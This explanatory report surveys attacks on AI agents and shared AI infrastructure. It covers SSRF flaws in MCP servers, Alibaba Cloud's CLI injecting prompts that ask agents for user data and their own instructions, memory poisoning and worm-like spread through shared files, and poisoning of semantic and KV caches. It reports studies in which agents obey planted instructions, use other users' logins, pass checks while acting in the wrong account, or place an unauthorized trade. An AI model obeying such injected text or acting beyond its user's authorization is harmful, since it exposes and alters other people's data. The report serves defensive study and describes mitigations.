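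The strongest public evidence, from October 2026, concerns the second step. Stanciuc (2026), in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*, reports that five organisations had fixed the same type of flaw in their MCP servers after Mohiuddin told them about it: Google, the bank JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital directorate and the Indonesian city of Tangerang. Mohiuddin also says five MCP servers run by the US federal government, including one for veterans' claims, still have open findings.

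The flaw is server-side request forgery (SSRF), in which an attacker makes a server send requests to places the attacker cannot reach directly. The MCP server fetches the web address an agent gives it without checking where it leads, so anyone who can influence the agent can point the server at the company's internal systems. On some cloud machines, a single request to one internal address returns the machine's own access credentials.

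A server that checks an address only once can be fooled by DNS rebinding, in which the attacker's domain name resolves to a harmless public address during the check and to an internal address when the server connects a moment later. Syed therefore wants servers to check at the time of connection and again after every redirect. Google's fix includes a guard against rebinding and lists of allowed and blocked addresses. As in Novee's findings, the danger comes from relying on a check after the situation has changed.

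The flaw's severity varied widely. Google's, in a tool that connects agents to databases, scored 8.0 out of 10. One at the security company Rapid7, which the Russian report also describes, scored 2.7. JPMorgan's, which Mohiuddin rates as medium, was in a server with two tools for fetching documents. One tool checked the domain against an approved list, and the other fetched any address it received. JPMorgan had adapted the server from an Amazon project, but that project never fetched addresses supplied by the caller, so the flaw did not come from Amazon.

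Mohiuddin predicted in May that teams with no code or owner in common would make this mistake independently, and regards the five fixes as confirmation. The fixes fit the prediction, but programmers were making the same mistake in web software long before agents existed, so one would expect to find it in a new kind of server anyway. Judging how common the problem is would also require knowing how many servers Mohiuddin examined to find the five confirmed flaws.

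Markus Vervier of the security firm X41 D-Sec considers protocol pivoting a form of prompt injection, not a new class of attack. Vervier is right about the first step, where an agent obeys text it should have treated as data. The flaws that the five organisations fixed also have an established name. The new term also covers the trust that one agent or server passes to the next, but Costello had already shown this within ServiceNow in 2025. To show that crossing protocols makes a difference, a researcher would need to demonstrate an attack that succeeds across two protocols but fails within either one alone. The fixes that Stanciuc describes do not show this, because each concerns a single MCP server.

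Whether the attack is called prompt injection or something new could affect which defences a company buys. Managers who see it only as prompt injection may concentrate on the agent that reads outside text and leave the agents behind it unprotected. Syed's draft, one person's proposal and not an adopted standard, recommends treating every value in a tool call as untrusted, even when the call comes from inside the company. That advice is sound whether or not the attack belongs to a new class.

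### When the platform writes the instructions

In all these cases, the platform delivered text that someone else had written, but in December 2026 a developer found that Alibaba Cloud, a large Chinese cloud provider, was sending its own instructions to its customers' agents. The developer, who posts as ZengLeiPro on the forum V2EX, had been using an agent with Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool, a program for managing cloud services through typed commands. After about an hour of frequent queries, some began to return errors and others a long block of English text addressed to the agent.

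The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) describes injected text that told the agent to send back the computer's login name and public IP address, the email address the developer used for code, and the location of the project's code repository. The text also told the agent to report its model, current task, instructions, limits, and available tools. The developer's queries, which concerned things like storage and billing, required none of this information.

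ZengLeiPro tested whether someone had tampered with the tool or the connection. A separate program received the same text over a connection with a valid Alibaba certificate, and the computer had no extra certificate that would have let a third party intercept the traffic. The text appeared only when a request carried the official tool's exact identifying string. IT之家's *官方 CLI 钓鱼提示词注入*, a Chinese news report, adds that changing the version number or processor type in that string brought back normal responses. All these tests were run on one person's machine, and another forum user could not reproduce the result.

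On 2 December, Alibaba Cloud confirmed that the text was its own. It said that frequent calls from an agent had triggered a security policy, and that the questions were meant to help it distinguish malicious automation from ordinary use. It promised to use such countermeasures only when it had conclusive evidence of abuse, and to stop sending them as prompts. Its explanation does not cover why the developer also received the text after a single request. The earlier hour of heavy use may have caused the account or machine to be flagged, but Alibaba Cloud has not confirmed this.

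The text crossed the boundary between a provider and its customer, which are separate organisations, although no second customer was involved. There is no evidence that any agent complied. ZengLeiPro sent nothing, and Alibaba Cloud has not said whether it received data from anyone else. By the definition used for the other cases, this was attempted manipulation because the text was meant to steer the agent into giving up information, even though the provider's purpose was defensive.

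A provider can already see much of what its customers do on its own systems, but questioning an agent on a developer's computer could also reveal private instructions, code kept elsewhere and tools from other companies. The text included a question about which cloud provider, if any, the computer was running on, and the answer could have been one of Alibaba's competitors. The valid certificate gave no protection because it showed only that the text came from Alibaba Cloud. The agent still had to treat the text as data and not as an order.

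## What happens when several users' agents share one memory?

When several users share one long-term memory, a note saved in one person's session can appear in someone else's weeks later. This can happen long after an attacker has left, or with no attacker involved.

### How a note loses its owner

*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) divides the life of a memory into six phases. At the end of a session, the agent or a separate program writes notes about what happened. The memory system stores these notes, often merging or shortening them. When a new request arrives, the system retrieves the notes that match it best and puts them in the context window, and the model acts on them. In the fifth phase, notes spread to other agents or users, and in the sixth, notes are removed.

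Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *No Attacker Needed*, describe writing and retrieval as two functions:

S′ = W(S, u, x, y, a)

z = R(S′, v, x′)

After an agent handles a user's request, the write function adds a record of the request, the agent's answer and its actions to the shared memory. When another user later makes a request, the retrieval function selects which records the agent will see. Neither function keeps the first user's records away from the second user unless a developer builds that in. The retrieval function can filter records by owner only if the write function saved the owner and every later step preserved it.

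A small programming mistake can break that chain. *Entity-Collision* (2026) describes a memory library in which a background step extracted facts from users' notes. If Alice wrote that she was meeting Mallory at 3 p.m., the step saved the meeting as a fact with an empty owner field. The library treated an empty field as system memory, which every user could read, so one user's agent could have read facts from another user's notes. The developers caught the error before it exposed any outside user, and fixed it with one line of code that copies the owner from the original note. The same mistake can occur wherever software creates an entry without knowing whose session it came from.

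A system can also store a record's owner but fail to check it on retrieval. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) tested a gateway that let groups of agents, called fleets, share a store within one tenant. The gateway could identify the requesting agent, and its rules barred low-trust agents from reading another fleet's records. But when an agent requested a record by its identifier, the code checked only the tenant before returning it. Search was somewhat more restrictive, though about 44% of searches from the wrong fleet still found the record. The flaw let agents read other fleets' records within the same organisation.

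Summaries are harder to control because they can reveal information that no single note contains. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) gives the example of a research group whose agent learns one member's preferred methods for crystallography experiments and saves them in a shared "playbook". When a colleague asks what the group is working on, the agent may draw on the playbook and reveal unpublished research. The first member might have been happy to share the methods but not the direction of the work.

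### Errors that need no attacker

Notes can also mislead an agent when nobody intends any harm. Yang and colleagues tested this on two GPT-4o agents with different kinds of shared memory. One, EHRAgent, writes code to query hospital databases and saves past questions and their solutions as examples. The other works in a simulated Slack workspace, where it can see every user's full conversation history.

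The researchers wrote 34 conventions that made sense for one user but would cause errors for others. For example, one user asked for the five most common laboratory tests and said that microbiology cultures should count as tests for a particular dashboard. When a later user asked for the five most common tests without that condition, the agent still included the cultures. In the Slack workspace, one user agreed that the "general" channel was only for official announcements. Another user later asked the agent to post a survey in the busiest channel. That channel was "general", but the agent posted the survey elsewhere, which halved the survey's audience.

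The team paired each convention with up to three later tasks that the agent could complete correctly without it, and ran each pair three times. The convention changed the result in 59.6% of runs on one hospital database, 70.7% on the other and 57.4% in Slack. In these cases, one user's convention accidentally caused errors in another user's tasks. This isn't manipulation in the sense used here, because there was no attacker, but a malicious user could write the same kind of note on purpose. The rates don't show how often this happens in ordinary use, because the researchers chose conventions that would cause errors and paired them with related tasks.

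Many of the errors would be hard to notice because the agent gave a wrong answer instead of no answer. Wrong answers made up 98% of failures on the second hospital database and 59% on the first. The first database has a more complicated structure, and the altered code crashed or returned nothing more often there.

Yang and colleagues then tried cleaning each record before it entered the shared store. A language model removed personal preferences and local rules, and if it could not separate them from the useful content, the system saved nothing. This cut the error rate from 57% to 6% in Slack, but only from 71% to 33% and from 60% to 41% on the hospital databases. The cleaner could delete a sentence asking for rounded figures, but it left the rounding function in the saved code, which the agent copied. Conventions that shaped the whole solution, such as the order of its steps, were the hardest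 to remove. A possible remedy is to save a cleaned description of the task and have the agent write new code each time.

### When does a stranger's password do damage?

In *Whose Credential Is It?*, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested what agents do with another user's password in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps with 99 fictional users. They put all 763 distinct logins from those users' histories into one store. For each of 414 tasks, they then checked whether the five notes that best matched the request included another user's login for an app the task required.

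They did for 84.7% of the required apps. Across 54 combinations of note style, search method and number of notes, the rate ranged from 28.9% to 99.6%. It fell to zero only when each user had a separate store.

Yet the agents rarely used the logins. When the notes described past sessions, DeepSeek's model never acted in another user's account in 60 runs. When the notes presented the logins as facts about the current user, it did so in three of 60 runs, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in none of 30. Agents in AppWorld can always look up their own user's password, and they usually did.

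So and colleagues built a stress test to find out what would make an agent use the wrong login. In an otherwise accurate memory, they replaced the user's login for one app with another person's working login. The memory then contained only that login for the app, recorded as the user's own. Each of the seven models tested used it in 28 to 33 of 35 runs (80% to 94%) and changed the other person's account in 4 to 15 runs (up to 43%).

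In these runs the agent was a confused deputy without an attacker, reading and changing one user's data while working for another user of the same agent. In Gmail it mostly read mail, and the count of changed accounts leaves out those reads. The usual measure of success could also miss the damage, since in 29 runs the agent passed AppWorld's official check while using someone else's account. When one user asked for a pair of earbuds, the agent bought them with another user's saved card, sent them to the card owner's address and passed all nine tests.

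#### Exposure, behaviour and state

The researchers split the risk into three factors:

Pr(S) = Pr(E) × Pr(B | E) × Pr(S | B)

E (exposure) means another user's credential reaches the context window, B (behaviour) means the agent acts in that user's account, and S (state) means the account changes. The vertical bar means "given that", so Pr(B | E) is the chance that the agent misuses a credential it has seen.

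Suppose, with invented numbers, that a service handles 10,000 tasks and 85% of them, or 8,500, expose another user's credential. If the agent uses the credential in 2% of those, it acts in the wrong account 170 times. If 30% of these actions change something, 51 tasks alter another user's account, about 0.5% of the total. An audit that counted only exposures would report 8,500 problems. If the agent instead used the credential 90% of the time, as in the stress test, 2,295 tasks would alter another user's account.

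The formula is exact only if the agent needs a credential from its context window to get into another account, and an account can change only through its owner's login. Both conditions hold in AppWorld. In a service where users can message each other or edit shared files, an agent could change someone's data without logging in to their account.

The stress test cannot show how common misuse is, because every run gives the agent a stranger's login and withholds the user's own. When the researchers restored the user's login alongside the stranger's, misuse fell from 31 of 35 runs to one for DeepSeek, and from 31 to none for Sonnet. Offering three strangers' logins instead of one also cut misuse, to ten runs for DeepSeek and three for Sonnet. Real services may also require a separate identity check. In a simulated shop that had one, DeepSeek's model often received other customers' records but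 accessed their data no more often than it did without memory.

However, part of the dangerous setting occurred naturally. For 79.5% of the required apps, every note retrieved from the shared store belonged to other users. When the researchers gave DeepSeek's model only the best-matching note and presented it as the user's record, the model used the wrong account in 34 to 36 of 60 runs. A developer could create those conditions by accident, for instance by retrieving only one note to save money and labeling it "your saved logins".

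### Naming the owner

The simplest remedy So and colleagues found was to add the owner's name to each note, so that "Earlier session" became "Earlier session for Norman Smith". They ran the same tasks with and without the names, changing nothing else. Misuse fell from 92 of the 305 paired runs to one. Four of the seven models accounted for 91 of those 92 runs, so for the other three the result shows only that they rarely misused notes of this kind.

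The names prevented misuse just as well when the usernames were phone numbers, so the agents weren't simply matching names to email addresses. With phone numbers, misuse by DeepSeek and Sonnet fell from 17 of 35 runs each to none.

How the owner was labelled made a large difference. A tag with the owner's name at the end of the line stopped all misuse by Grok 4.7 but barely affected Sonnet, which still used the wrong login in 28 of 35 runs. Putting the owner's name at the start of the line cut Sonnet's misuse to three runs. A general instruction to use only the current user's credentials was less effective than either putting the name at the start or including it in the sentence, and Sonnet still misused logins in 25 runs.

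Agents completed fewer tasks when the memory named owners in full sentences, even when it held only the user's own logins. The three models in this comparison completed 25, 15 and 17 of 35 tasks with this memory, against 30, 19 and 20 with no memory. The sentence format may explain more of the drop than the names do, because agents were about as unlikely to use stored passwords when the sentences named nobody. With a label at the start of an ordinary record instead, they used stored passwords as often as before.

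A wrong owner label can lead an agent to use a stranger's login. When every note named the current user as its owner, including the note with the stranger's login, DeepSeek used that login in 13 of 35 runs and Sonnet in 19. When the label was at the start of the line, the counts were 32 and 30, about the same as with no label. The owner's name therefore has to come from the login system, which records whose session it is, and not from the conversation or a model's guess.

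An attacker who can insert an unverified claim of authorisation into the prompt could use even correct labels to direct the agent to a particular victim. When the researchers added such a claim, DeepSeek acted in the named person's account in nine of ten runs and Sonnet in eight. Neither did so without the claim.

### Separate stores and ownership filters

A labeled note still reaches the model, which may disclose it. To keep other users' notes from the model, a provider can divide the store by user, filter notes by owner during the search, or check who owns the selected notes just before passing them to the model. Lin and colleagues report that in MemLeak, a 2026 study with synthetic users, any one of these measures was enough to block disclosure from a pooled store. *Authorization Before Context* (2026) takes the last approach, checking the assembled context against the people who will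 see the answer, but it also relies on synthetic data.

All of these need each memory to have the correct owner recorded. The bug in *Entity-Collision*, for example, would have let Alice's meeting pass an ownership filter as system memory. Recovering missing owners afterwards is unreliable. When So and colleagues gave a language model the list of users and asked it who owned each unnamed note, it identified the owner of 69% of them, but of none where the username was a phone number.

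A filter based on those guesses still prevented all misuse in a test where DeepSeek's model, without it, used the wrong account in 35 of 60 runs. But the filter left the agent with no notes for 44 to 48 of the 60 tasks, because most of the notes retrieved belonged to other people. The order of the steps probably matters. If the system selects five notes from everyone's and then discards those of other users, it may discard all five, but if it searches only the user's own notes, it can still find a useful one that ranked sixth overall.

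Separate stores also prevent one person's work from helping another, which is the main benefit of a shared memory. A hospital might want its database agent to reuse a good query no matter who first asked for it. It could keep notes private and copy selected ones into a common store after a review, but the review would have to catch the kind of local convention that survived Yang and colleagues' cleaning. Separate stores also don't protect a user from a hostile note in their own store.

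### Notes that outlive the attacker

An attacker can exploit a shared memory without special access. Yang and colleagues describe MINJA, a 2025 attack in which a user asks an agent ordinary-looking questions that lead it to save a misleading record. The same agent later retrieves the record while working for another user and acts on it.

An outsider can also plant a note in an agent's memory through an email or web page. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) measured how long such a note stays effective. They added one hostile instruction to a tool's output in the first session, then gave the agent a series of normal tasks with no further help from the attacker. In these tests, an outsider steered one user's agent and no second user was involved, but agents sharing a memory would write and retrieve notes in the same way.

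The team tested five open-source memory systems with GPT-5.6 Luna. The table gives the results for tasks within one area of work, such as banking or travel.

| Memory system | Runs that stored the instruction | Later tasks that retrieved it | Later tasks in which the agent obeyed | Runs in which it obeyed at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 21.0% | 45.7% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 7.8% | 24.7% |
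| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 15.3% | 16.7% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 14.5% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 20.4% | 38.7% |

The memory systems usually stored the instruction. Mem0 stored it least often, perhaps because it extracts short facts from each session and drops the rest. Graphiti nearly always stored it but retrieved it in only a third of later tasks. In one run the researchers inspected, Graphiti had saved the instruction word for word, but its search returned only related facts that omitted it.

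When another model rewrote the instruction to suit each memory system, the agent obeyed it in 9% to 46% of later tasks. With A-MEM, the worst case, it obeyed at least once in 71% of runs. An agent that followed the instruction might also record what it had done, creating a second note that supported the first.

A fuller memory weakened the attack. After about 50 sessions of harmless conversation, and with tasks from several areas of work, the agent obeyed the attacker in at most 5.3% of later tasks, and never with Letta. With Memora, the agent rarely obeyed on any single task, but each run had so many tasks that it obeyed at least once in 45% of runs.

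#### Planting and triggering

*After the Attacker Leaves* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates two stages of such an attack. The agent first has to save the instruction, and then has to follow it in a later session. The paper's benchmark, CarryoverBench, gives a personal assistant a memory file that the software loads at the start of every session, and a file of scheduled tasks that the assistant carries out every 30 minutes by default, even when its user is away. An outsider plants one instruction, often to send private data to an address the outsider controls, and has no further contact with the assistant. As in MemoryDojo, an outsider attacks one user's agent, but here the attacker can often read data as well as steer the agent.

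The models differed most in how often they saved the instruction to memory. GPT-5.4 did so in 8.3% of the 36 memory tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 22.2% and Qwen3-235B in 66.7%. Once the instruction was saved, GPT-5.4 followed it in each of five later sessions. The other models followed it less consistently, but none showed a steady decline. Models would probably follow it less often in practice, since the later sessions all repeated one request on a subject related to the planted note. The tests also did not include Claude Opus 5, which resisted nearly all injections in the tests described earlier, and a model that never saves the instruction cannot follow it in later sessions.

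Xu and colleagues then tried a provenance check, marking both files as untrusted whenever the agent read them. Overall attack success fell from 66.7% to 48.5% for Qwen3, from 24.2% to 12.1% for GLM-5 and from 16.7% to 3.0% for Sonnet. Nearly all the improvement came from agents saving fewer hostile instructions. In most cases, an agent that had saved one was about as likely to follow it as without the marking. Telling the agents that they could inspect and edit the files did not make them less likely to follow saved instructions either, because they never removed anything.

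The owner labels in *Whose Credential Is It?* were also only text, yet they worked much better, possibly because a name gives the model something specific to compare with the user it is serving. A warning that applies to the whole file doesn't help the model distinguish a real preference from a planted one.

A planted note can work without containing an instruction. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on attacks that left either instructions or false facts in an agent's stored state. False facts worked in 45.6% of cases on average, compared with 24.2% and 26.8% for two kinds of instruction. In one simulated shop, a user asked the agent to delete a discontinued product, and the agent did so using a product number that the attacker had supplied. The request was genuine and the agent chose the right tool, so a detector for hostile commands would have had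 little to find.

Li and colleagues tested three defences on four of the models. The best one used a separate program to examine tool outputs and block unsafe notes before the agent could save them, and it cut average attack success from 31.8% to 16.4%. Lin and colleagues describe stricter designs in which software outside the model keeps a signed record of where each note came from and checks that record before a sensitive action. If the agent summarised a stranger's email and rewrote the summary as a preference of the user, the software could still treat it as the stranger's words. This depends on the software recording the source correctly.

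### Private memories linked by shared files

Separate assistants with private memories do not fully isolate users who exchange files. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) simulated groups of 3 to 12 people who asked their assistants to read, write and edit documents for one another. The assistants could not communicate directly or see each other's memories.

The attacker placed instructions in one document. An assistant that read it might save the attacker's goal, along with an instruction to send every new document through an outside service the attacker controlled. The service added a copy of the attacker's instructions to each document and sent it back. When the user shared one of these altered documents, a colleague's assistant could pick up the same instructions.

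The first document affected at least one assistant in 78% to 100% of runs, depending on the model. On average, the attacker's goal reached 38% of assistants running GPT-5.6 Luna and 98% of those running DeepSeek-V4-Pro. In larger simulations with 30 people, it reached 60% to 80% of assistants running Luna and spread through chains of up to eight assistants. The attack crossed between assistants belonging to different users, who could share a workplace or hold unrelated accounts. Of the assistants it steered, 96% to 100% also sent documents to the attacker's service, where the attacker could read them.

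The researchers needed 4,002 test jobs to find wording for the attack that worked on Luna, and gave up on Grok 4.6 after 571 because of the cost. This version of the attack also requires assistants that can contact an unknown outside service, so blocking such connections would stop it. A weaker version relies only on the assistants' own memories. A classifier that checked whether each new memory came from someone other than the user caught every infected memory, but also flagged four of 24 harmless ones.

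Clearing an assistant's memory may not end an outbreak, because the next infected document can start it again. In one simulation, a single document was still affecting new assistants 41 steps after it was created. Removing a malicious note from a memory is also difficult, because other notes may already draw on it. Lin and colleagues describe LinEra, a system that deletes a source together with everything derived from it. Deleting 1% of the conversation erased 73% of the derived memories when notes summarised whole sessions, but only 3.8% when each note covered four turns. A provider that wants to remove one user's malicious content without destroying everyone else's notes therefore has a reason to keep notes small, and it has to make that choice before an attack.

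## Can one customer change another's answers through shared model-serving systems?

Even if a provider keeps every user's memory separate, requests from different customers often run on the same model servers, which cache work from earlier requests and reuse it for later ones. Customers' requests overlap a great deal, and may begin with the same instructions, include the same document or ask the same question in slightly different words. A cache shared by all customers can therefore reuse more work than one that serves a single customer, which saves more computing and returns answers sooner.

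One customer's request can leave data in a shared semantic cache or KV cache that changes another customer's answer. A match in a semantic cache returns a finished answer without running the model, while a match in a KV cache only lets the model skip reprocessing some text before it writes a new answer. Attackers can also guess what others have asked by timing responses, since responses are faster when text is cached, but this doesn't change anyone's answer.

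### Reusing whole answers

A semantic cache relies on an embedding model, which turns a piece of text into a list of numbers called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cache compares two embeddings by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. It returns the stored answer if

cos(E(k), E(q)) ≥ τ

where k is the stored question, q is the new one, E(k) and E(q) are their embeddings, and τ is a threshold that the operator sets.

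This example uses embeddings of two numbers, although real ones contain hundreds. Suppose the stored question has the embedding (0.6, 0.8) and the similarity threshold is 0.8. A new question at (0.8, 0.6) has a similarity of 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96, so the cache returns the old answer. A question at (1, 0) has a similarity of 0.6, so the model writes a new answer.

The rule compares the questions but doesn't check whether one answer is right for both. For example, a question about cancelling a hotel booking two days before arrival uses almost the same words as one about cancelling a day before, but the hotel may charge only for the later cancellation. In *Similarity Is Not Validity*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) replayed real prompts from LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots, with no attacker involved. At a similarity threshold of 0.90, 84.2% of the matches paired prompts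 that needed different answers, according to the benchmark's labels.

*From Similarity to Vulnerability* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a lower bound on how often a cache returns wrong answers. If a stored answer is right for a share v of incoming questions, but the cache returns it for a larger share h, then at least 1 − v/h of those returns are wrong. For example, if v is 5% and h is 8%, at least 37.5% of the returns are wrong.

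### Planting an answer for someone else

CacheAttack, which Zhang, Liu and colleagues published in January 2026, causes such a mismatch on purpose. The attacker is an ordinary user who can send prompts and see the responses, but cannot edit the cache or see its embedding model or threshold. They write a malicious prompt and add text that moves its embedding close to that of a question other people are likely to ask. The service answers the prompt and caches the response. When someone later asks the ordinary question, the cache returns the response to the malicious prompt.

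The attacker searches for the extra text using a public embedding model, then uses response times to check whether it works on the real service. The researchers tested this on GPTCache, an open-source semantic cache, with a threshold of 0.8 and Qwen3-8B as the language model. They used 50 ordinary questions and 4,185 malicious prompts. The ordinary question retrieved the planted entry in 83.1% of attempts, and the answer also showed the malicious behaviour in 77.1% of attempts. The planted entry came back in 78.2% of attempts on a cache built with Amazon's Bedrock service and 86.7% on one built with Microsoft's Azure API Management.

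The attack's success rate depends on which model the attacker practises on. In the GPTCache test, the attacker practised on a model called BGE while the cache used another called E5. When the researchers compared four embedding models, this pairing had the highest success rate of any two different models, at 86.9%. The worst pairing worked in 49.8% of attempts, so an attacker who practises on a poorly matched model may fail about half the time, but can try again.

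The attacker steers the victim's answer without reading the victim's question. This can happen between organisations only if they share a cache. The Amazon and Microsoft setups follow guides for adding a cache to one's own application, so the attacker and victim would usually be users of the same application. The tests do not show that either provider shares stored answers among all its customers.

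The damage can be greater when an agent stores tool calls. In another test, a match made the agent skip its own reasoning and reuse a stored tool call and its result. The attack produced a match in 90.6% of cases. Correct tool choices fell from 93.2% to 8.7%, and correct answers from 87.0% to 3.2%. (The paper defines the rates under attack inconsistently, but its discussion treats them as falls in correct results.)

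The researchers also simulated a trading agent. The attacker first got it to cache a response containing an order to sell 5,000 shares. A victim then asked a harmless question about market news, and the agent placed the order from the victim's account. Without the planted response, the agent made no trades. An operator could prevent the unauthorized order by never executing cached tool calls, though the victim might still receive bad advice.

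### Can a cache recognise a planted answer?

*Similarity Is Not Validity*, a September 2026 paper that shares several authors with the CacheAttack study, proposes a defence based on how attackers build their prompts. A planted prompt usually has one part that resembles the victim's question and another that produces the bad answer. If the cache removes the second part, the rest should be closer to the victim's question, whereas removing part of an honest question usually makes it less similar.

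Zhang, Yao and colleagues call the change Deletion Gain:

DG(k, q) = max cos(E(s), E(q)) − cos(E(k), E(q))

where s ranges over shortened versions of the stored question k. Suppose a planted prompt has a similarity of 0.91 to the victim's question, and its first half alone has a similarity of 0.96. The gain is 0.05. An honest paraphrase might go from 0.94 to 0.90 even with the best cut, a gain of −0.04.

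Harmless phrases such as "please answer briefly" can also produce a positive gain, so the cache rejects a match only if a second test, the Answer Check, flags it too. The Answer Check looks for signs that the removed text affected the stored answer, such as words that appear in both but not in the new question.

The researchers compared this with other defences, setting each to reject about 5% of good matches. They tested the defences against three kinds of attack, each with about 800 planted entries.

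| Kind of attack | Blocked by raising the similarity threshold | Blocked by the new defence | Attack success without any defence | Attack success with the new defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CacheAttack's optimised text | 95.5% | 98.2% | 91.6% | 1.4% |
| A wrong answer added to a question | 37.2% | 95.6% | 80.2% | 2.6% |
| A question fluently reworded to suggest a wrong answer | 24.0% | 82.0% | 30.0% | 0.6% |

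Raising the threshold alone stopped nearly all of CacheAttack's entries, so an operator who tunes the threshold on real traffic may be less exposed to CacheAttack than its original results suggest. But a higher threshold did much less against fluent text, which an attacker can write without special optimisation.

Attackers who knew about the new defence could get past it more often, but the changes they made usually stopped the attack from working. When they revised their prompts after seeing the defence's scores, it blocked only 33.0% of entries. Most of the others no longer produced the wrong answer, so overall success still fell from 26.2% to 2.5%. The most effective adaptive attack succeeded in 8.7% of cases, compared with 58.7% without the defence.

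The defence adds about 0.02 to 0.11 milliseconds per match because it does most of its computation when it stores an entry. Asking a language model to judge each match took 4.4 seconds. In one replay, the share of questions the cache could answer fell from 100% to 92.6%. The defence also assumes that the stored question includes everything the attacker wrote, which may not be true in a long conversation. It is much weaker against accidental mismatches, and the published rates imply that it removed only about 35% of those in the LMArena test.

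### Reusing a document's hidden history

A KV cache works inside the model. For each token, every layer of the model computes a key and a value, which are both lists of numbers. When the model processes a later token, it compares that token's query, a third list, with the earlier keys and combines the earlier values according to how well they match:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, d is the length of each key, and softmax turns the match scores into weights that add up to 1. Each layer builds on the previous one, so a token's key and value come to depend on all the text before it. For example, the word "free" gets a different key and value after "breakfast is" than after "breakfast is not".

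Prefix caching, the usual way to reuse these numbers, works only for text that matches an earlier request from the beginning. vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, divides text into blocks of 16 tokens and labels each with a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the block's text and the previous block's hash. A difference anywhere earlier in the text therefore changes the label. A match returns the numbers the model would have computed anyway, so an attacker cannot influence them through ordinary requests.

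Prefix caching misses many repeats, such as when two customers send the same document after different instructions. Position-independent reuse catches these repeats by matching a chunk of text wherever it appears, but the stored values still reflect the text that came before the chunk when it was first processed. Engineers had treated this as an accuracy problem and dealt with it by recomputing 10% to 20% of the tokens.

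Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HIJACKKV*, showed that it is also a security problem. Their attacker sends a request containing specially written text followed by a document that others often use, such as a company's list of common questions. The service stores the document's keys and values, which the attacker's text has influenced. When someone else sends the same document with a question, the service reuses the stored keys and values, and the model may give the answer the attacker chose.

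Unlike in an indirect prompt injection, the victim's context window never contains hostile text, so a detector that scans the victim's request would find only an ordinary document and question.

The researchers tested three models of about eight billion parameters on general and medical questions, with 200 questions from each dataset. About 30% of each victim's text came from the altered cache, and the system recomputed 10% of the reused tokens. With CacheBlend, a published method for choosing which tokens to recompute, the models gave the wrong answer the attacker had chosen in 80% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. In one test where only 10% of the text came from the cache, the attack still worked in 71% of cases. A plain instruction in front of the document worked in only 17.5% of cases, so the attack depends on optimised text.

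These results assume that the attacker has a copy of the victim's model to practise on. When the researchers practised on Llama-3.1-8B and attacked the much larger Llama-3.3-70B, the answer changed in about 75% of cases, but it was the one the attacker wanted in only 37%. Among smaller models, the attacker's chosen answer came up in about 13% of cases on average for Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-1B, but in 42% to 46% for Llama-3.2-3B. An attacker without a copy of the model can therefore disrupt answers more reliably than steer them, in both cases without reading the victim's request.

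Recomputing more tokens makes the attack less successful but gives up much of the speed that the cache was meant to provide. With CacheBlend, recomputing half the reused tokens lowered the attack's success rate to 38%. In a separate test of possible fixes, recomputing 80% lowered it to 11.5% or 13.0%, depending on the method, with about 3.5 times the overhead of recomputing 20%.

The attack requires position-independent reuse and a cache that different users share. Zhang, Wang and colleagues name LMCache, which commercialises CacheBlend, as a platform that already offers this kind of reuse, but they do not say how many services have enabled it. Ordinary prefix caching resists the attack, so a large AI provider's use of caching does not by itself show that its customers are exposed. The researchers ran their tests on their own server and do not identify a commercial service where one customer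 could attack another.

### What it costs to keep caches apart

The most direct defence is to let each tenant reuse only its own entries in the semantic cache. Zhang, Liu and colleagues note that this would stop one user's planted answer from reaching another. It would also lead to more model calls and duplicate entries, though they did not measure this overhead.

Giving each customer a separate cache can require many more model calls. Suppose, for example, that 200 hotels each ask the same 50 questions ten times a day, and the answers are the same for all of them. If the caches start empty, a shared cache needs 50 model calls for the day's 100,000 requests, while separate caches need 10,000 in total. The share of questions answered from the cache falls only from 99.95% to 90%, but the service runs the model 200 times as often. The increase would be much smaller if the hotels mostly asked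 about their own bookings, because they could rarely share answers anyway.

Separate KV caches also take more memory. A 16-token block takes about 2.25 MiB for Qwen3-8B, according to Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026) in *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems*. Instructions 1,600 tokens long would fill 100 blocks, or 225 MiB, and separate copies for 200 tenants would take about 44 GiB.

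Operators can separate tenants' KV caches with a salt, an extra value hashed along with the text. Tenants with different salts get different hashes for the same text, so they can't reuse each other's cached blocks. vLLM supports salts but doesn't use them by default. If an operator gives a whole group the same salt, the group's members can still share cached blocks.

Salting means something different in the CacheAttack study, where the operator adds one secret string to every question before computing its embedding, to make the attacker's practice model less accurate. All users still share the cache. Zhang, Liu and colleagues found that this reduced the rate at which victims received planted entries by at most 21 percentage points. In *Similarity Is Not Validity*, this kind of salting blocked every CacheAttack entry but only 37.5% of the fluently reworded ones. The better result against CacheAttack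 is probably due to a stricter threshold as well as the salt.

#### When the outer cache ignores the salt

A large service runs many copies of a model, each with its own KV cache, and may add a cache that all the copies share. Song, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Provenance in Shared KV Caches for LLM Serving*, examined three connectors that link vLLM to such a shared cache. None received the tenant's salt from vLLM. Each copy's own cache kept two tenants apart, but the shared cache treated their requests as the same when the text and model name matched.

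In tests on two of the connectors, a request with no salt or a different salt could reuse a salted tenant's blocks. By timing responses, an attacker could identify with 93% accuracy which of 100 candidate prompts a victim had sent. vLLM introduced the salt to prevent this kind of leak. Reusing blocks this way does not change the victim's answer when the model and all the preceding text are the same.

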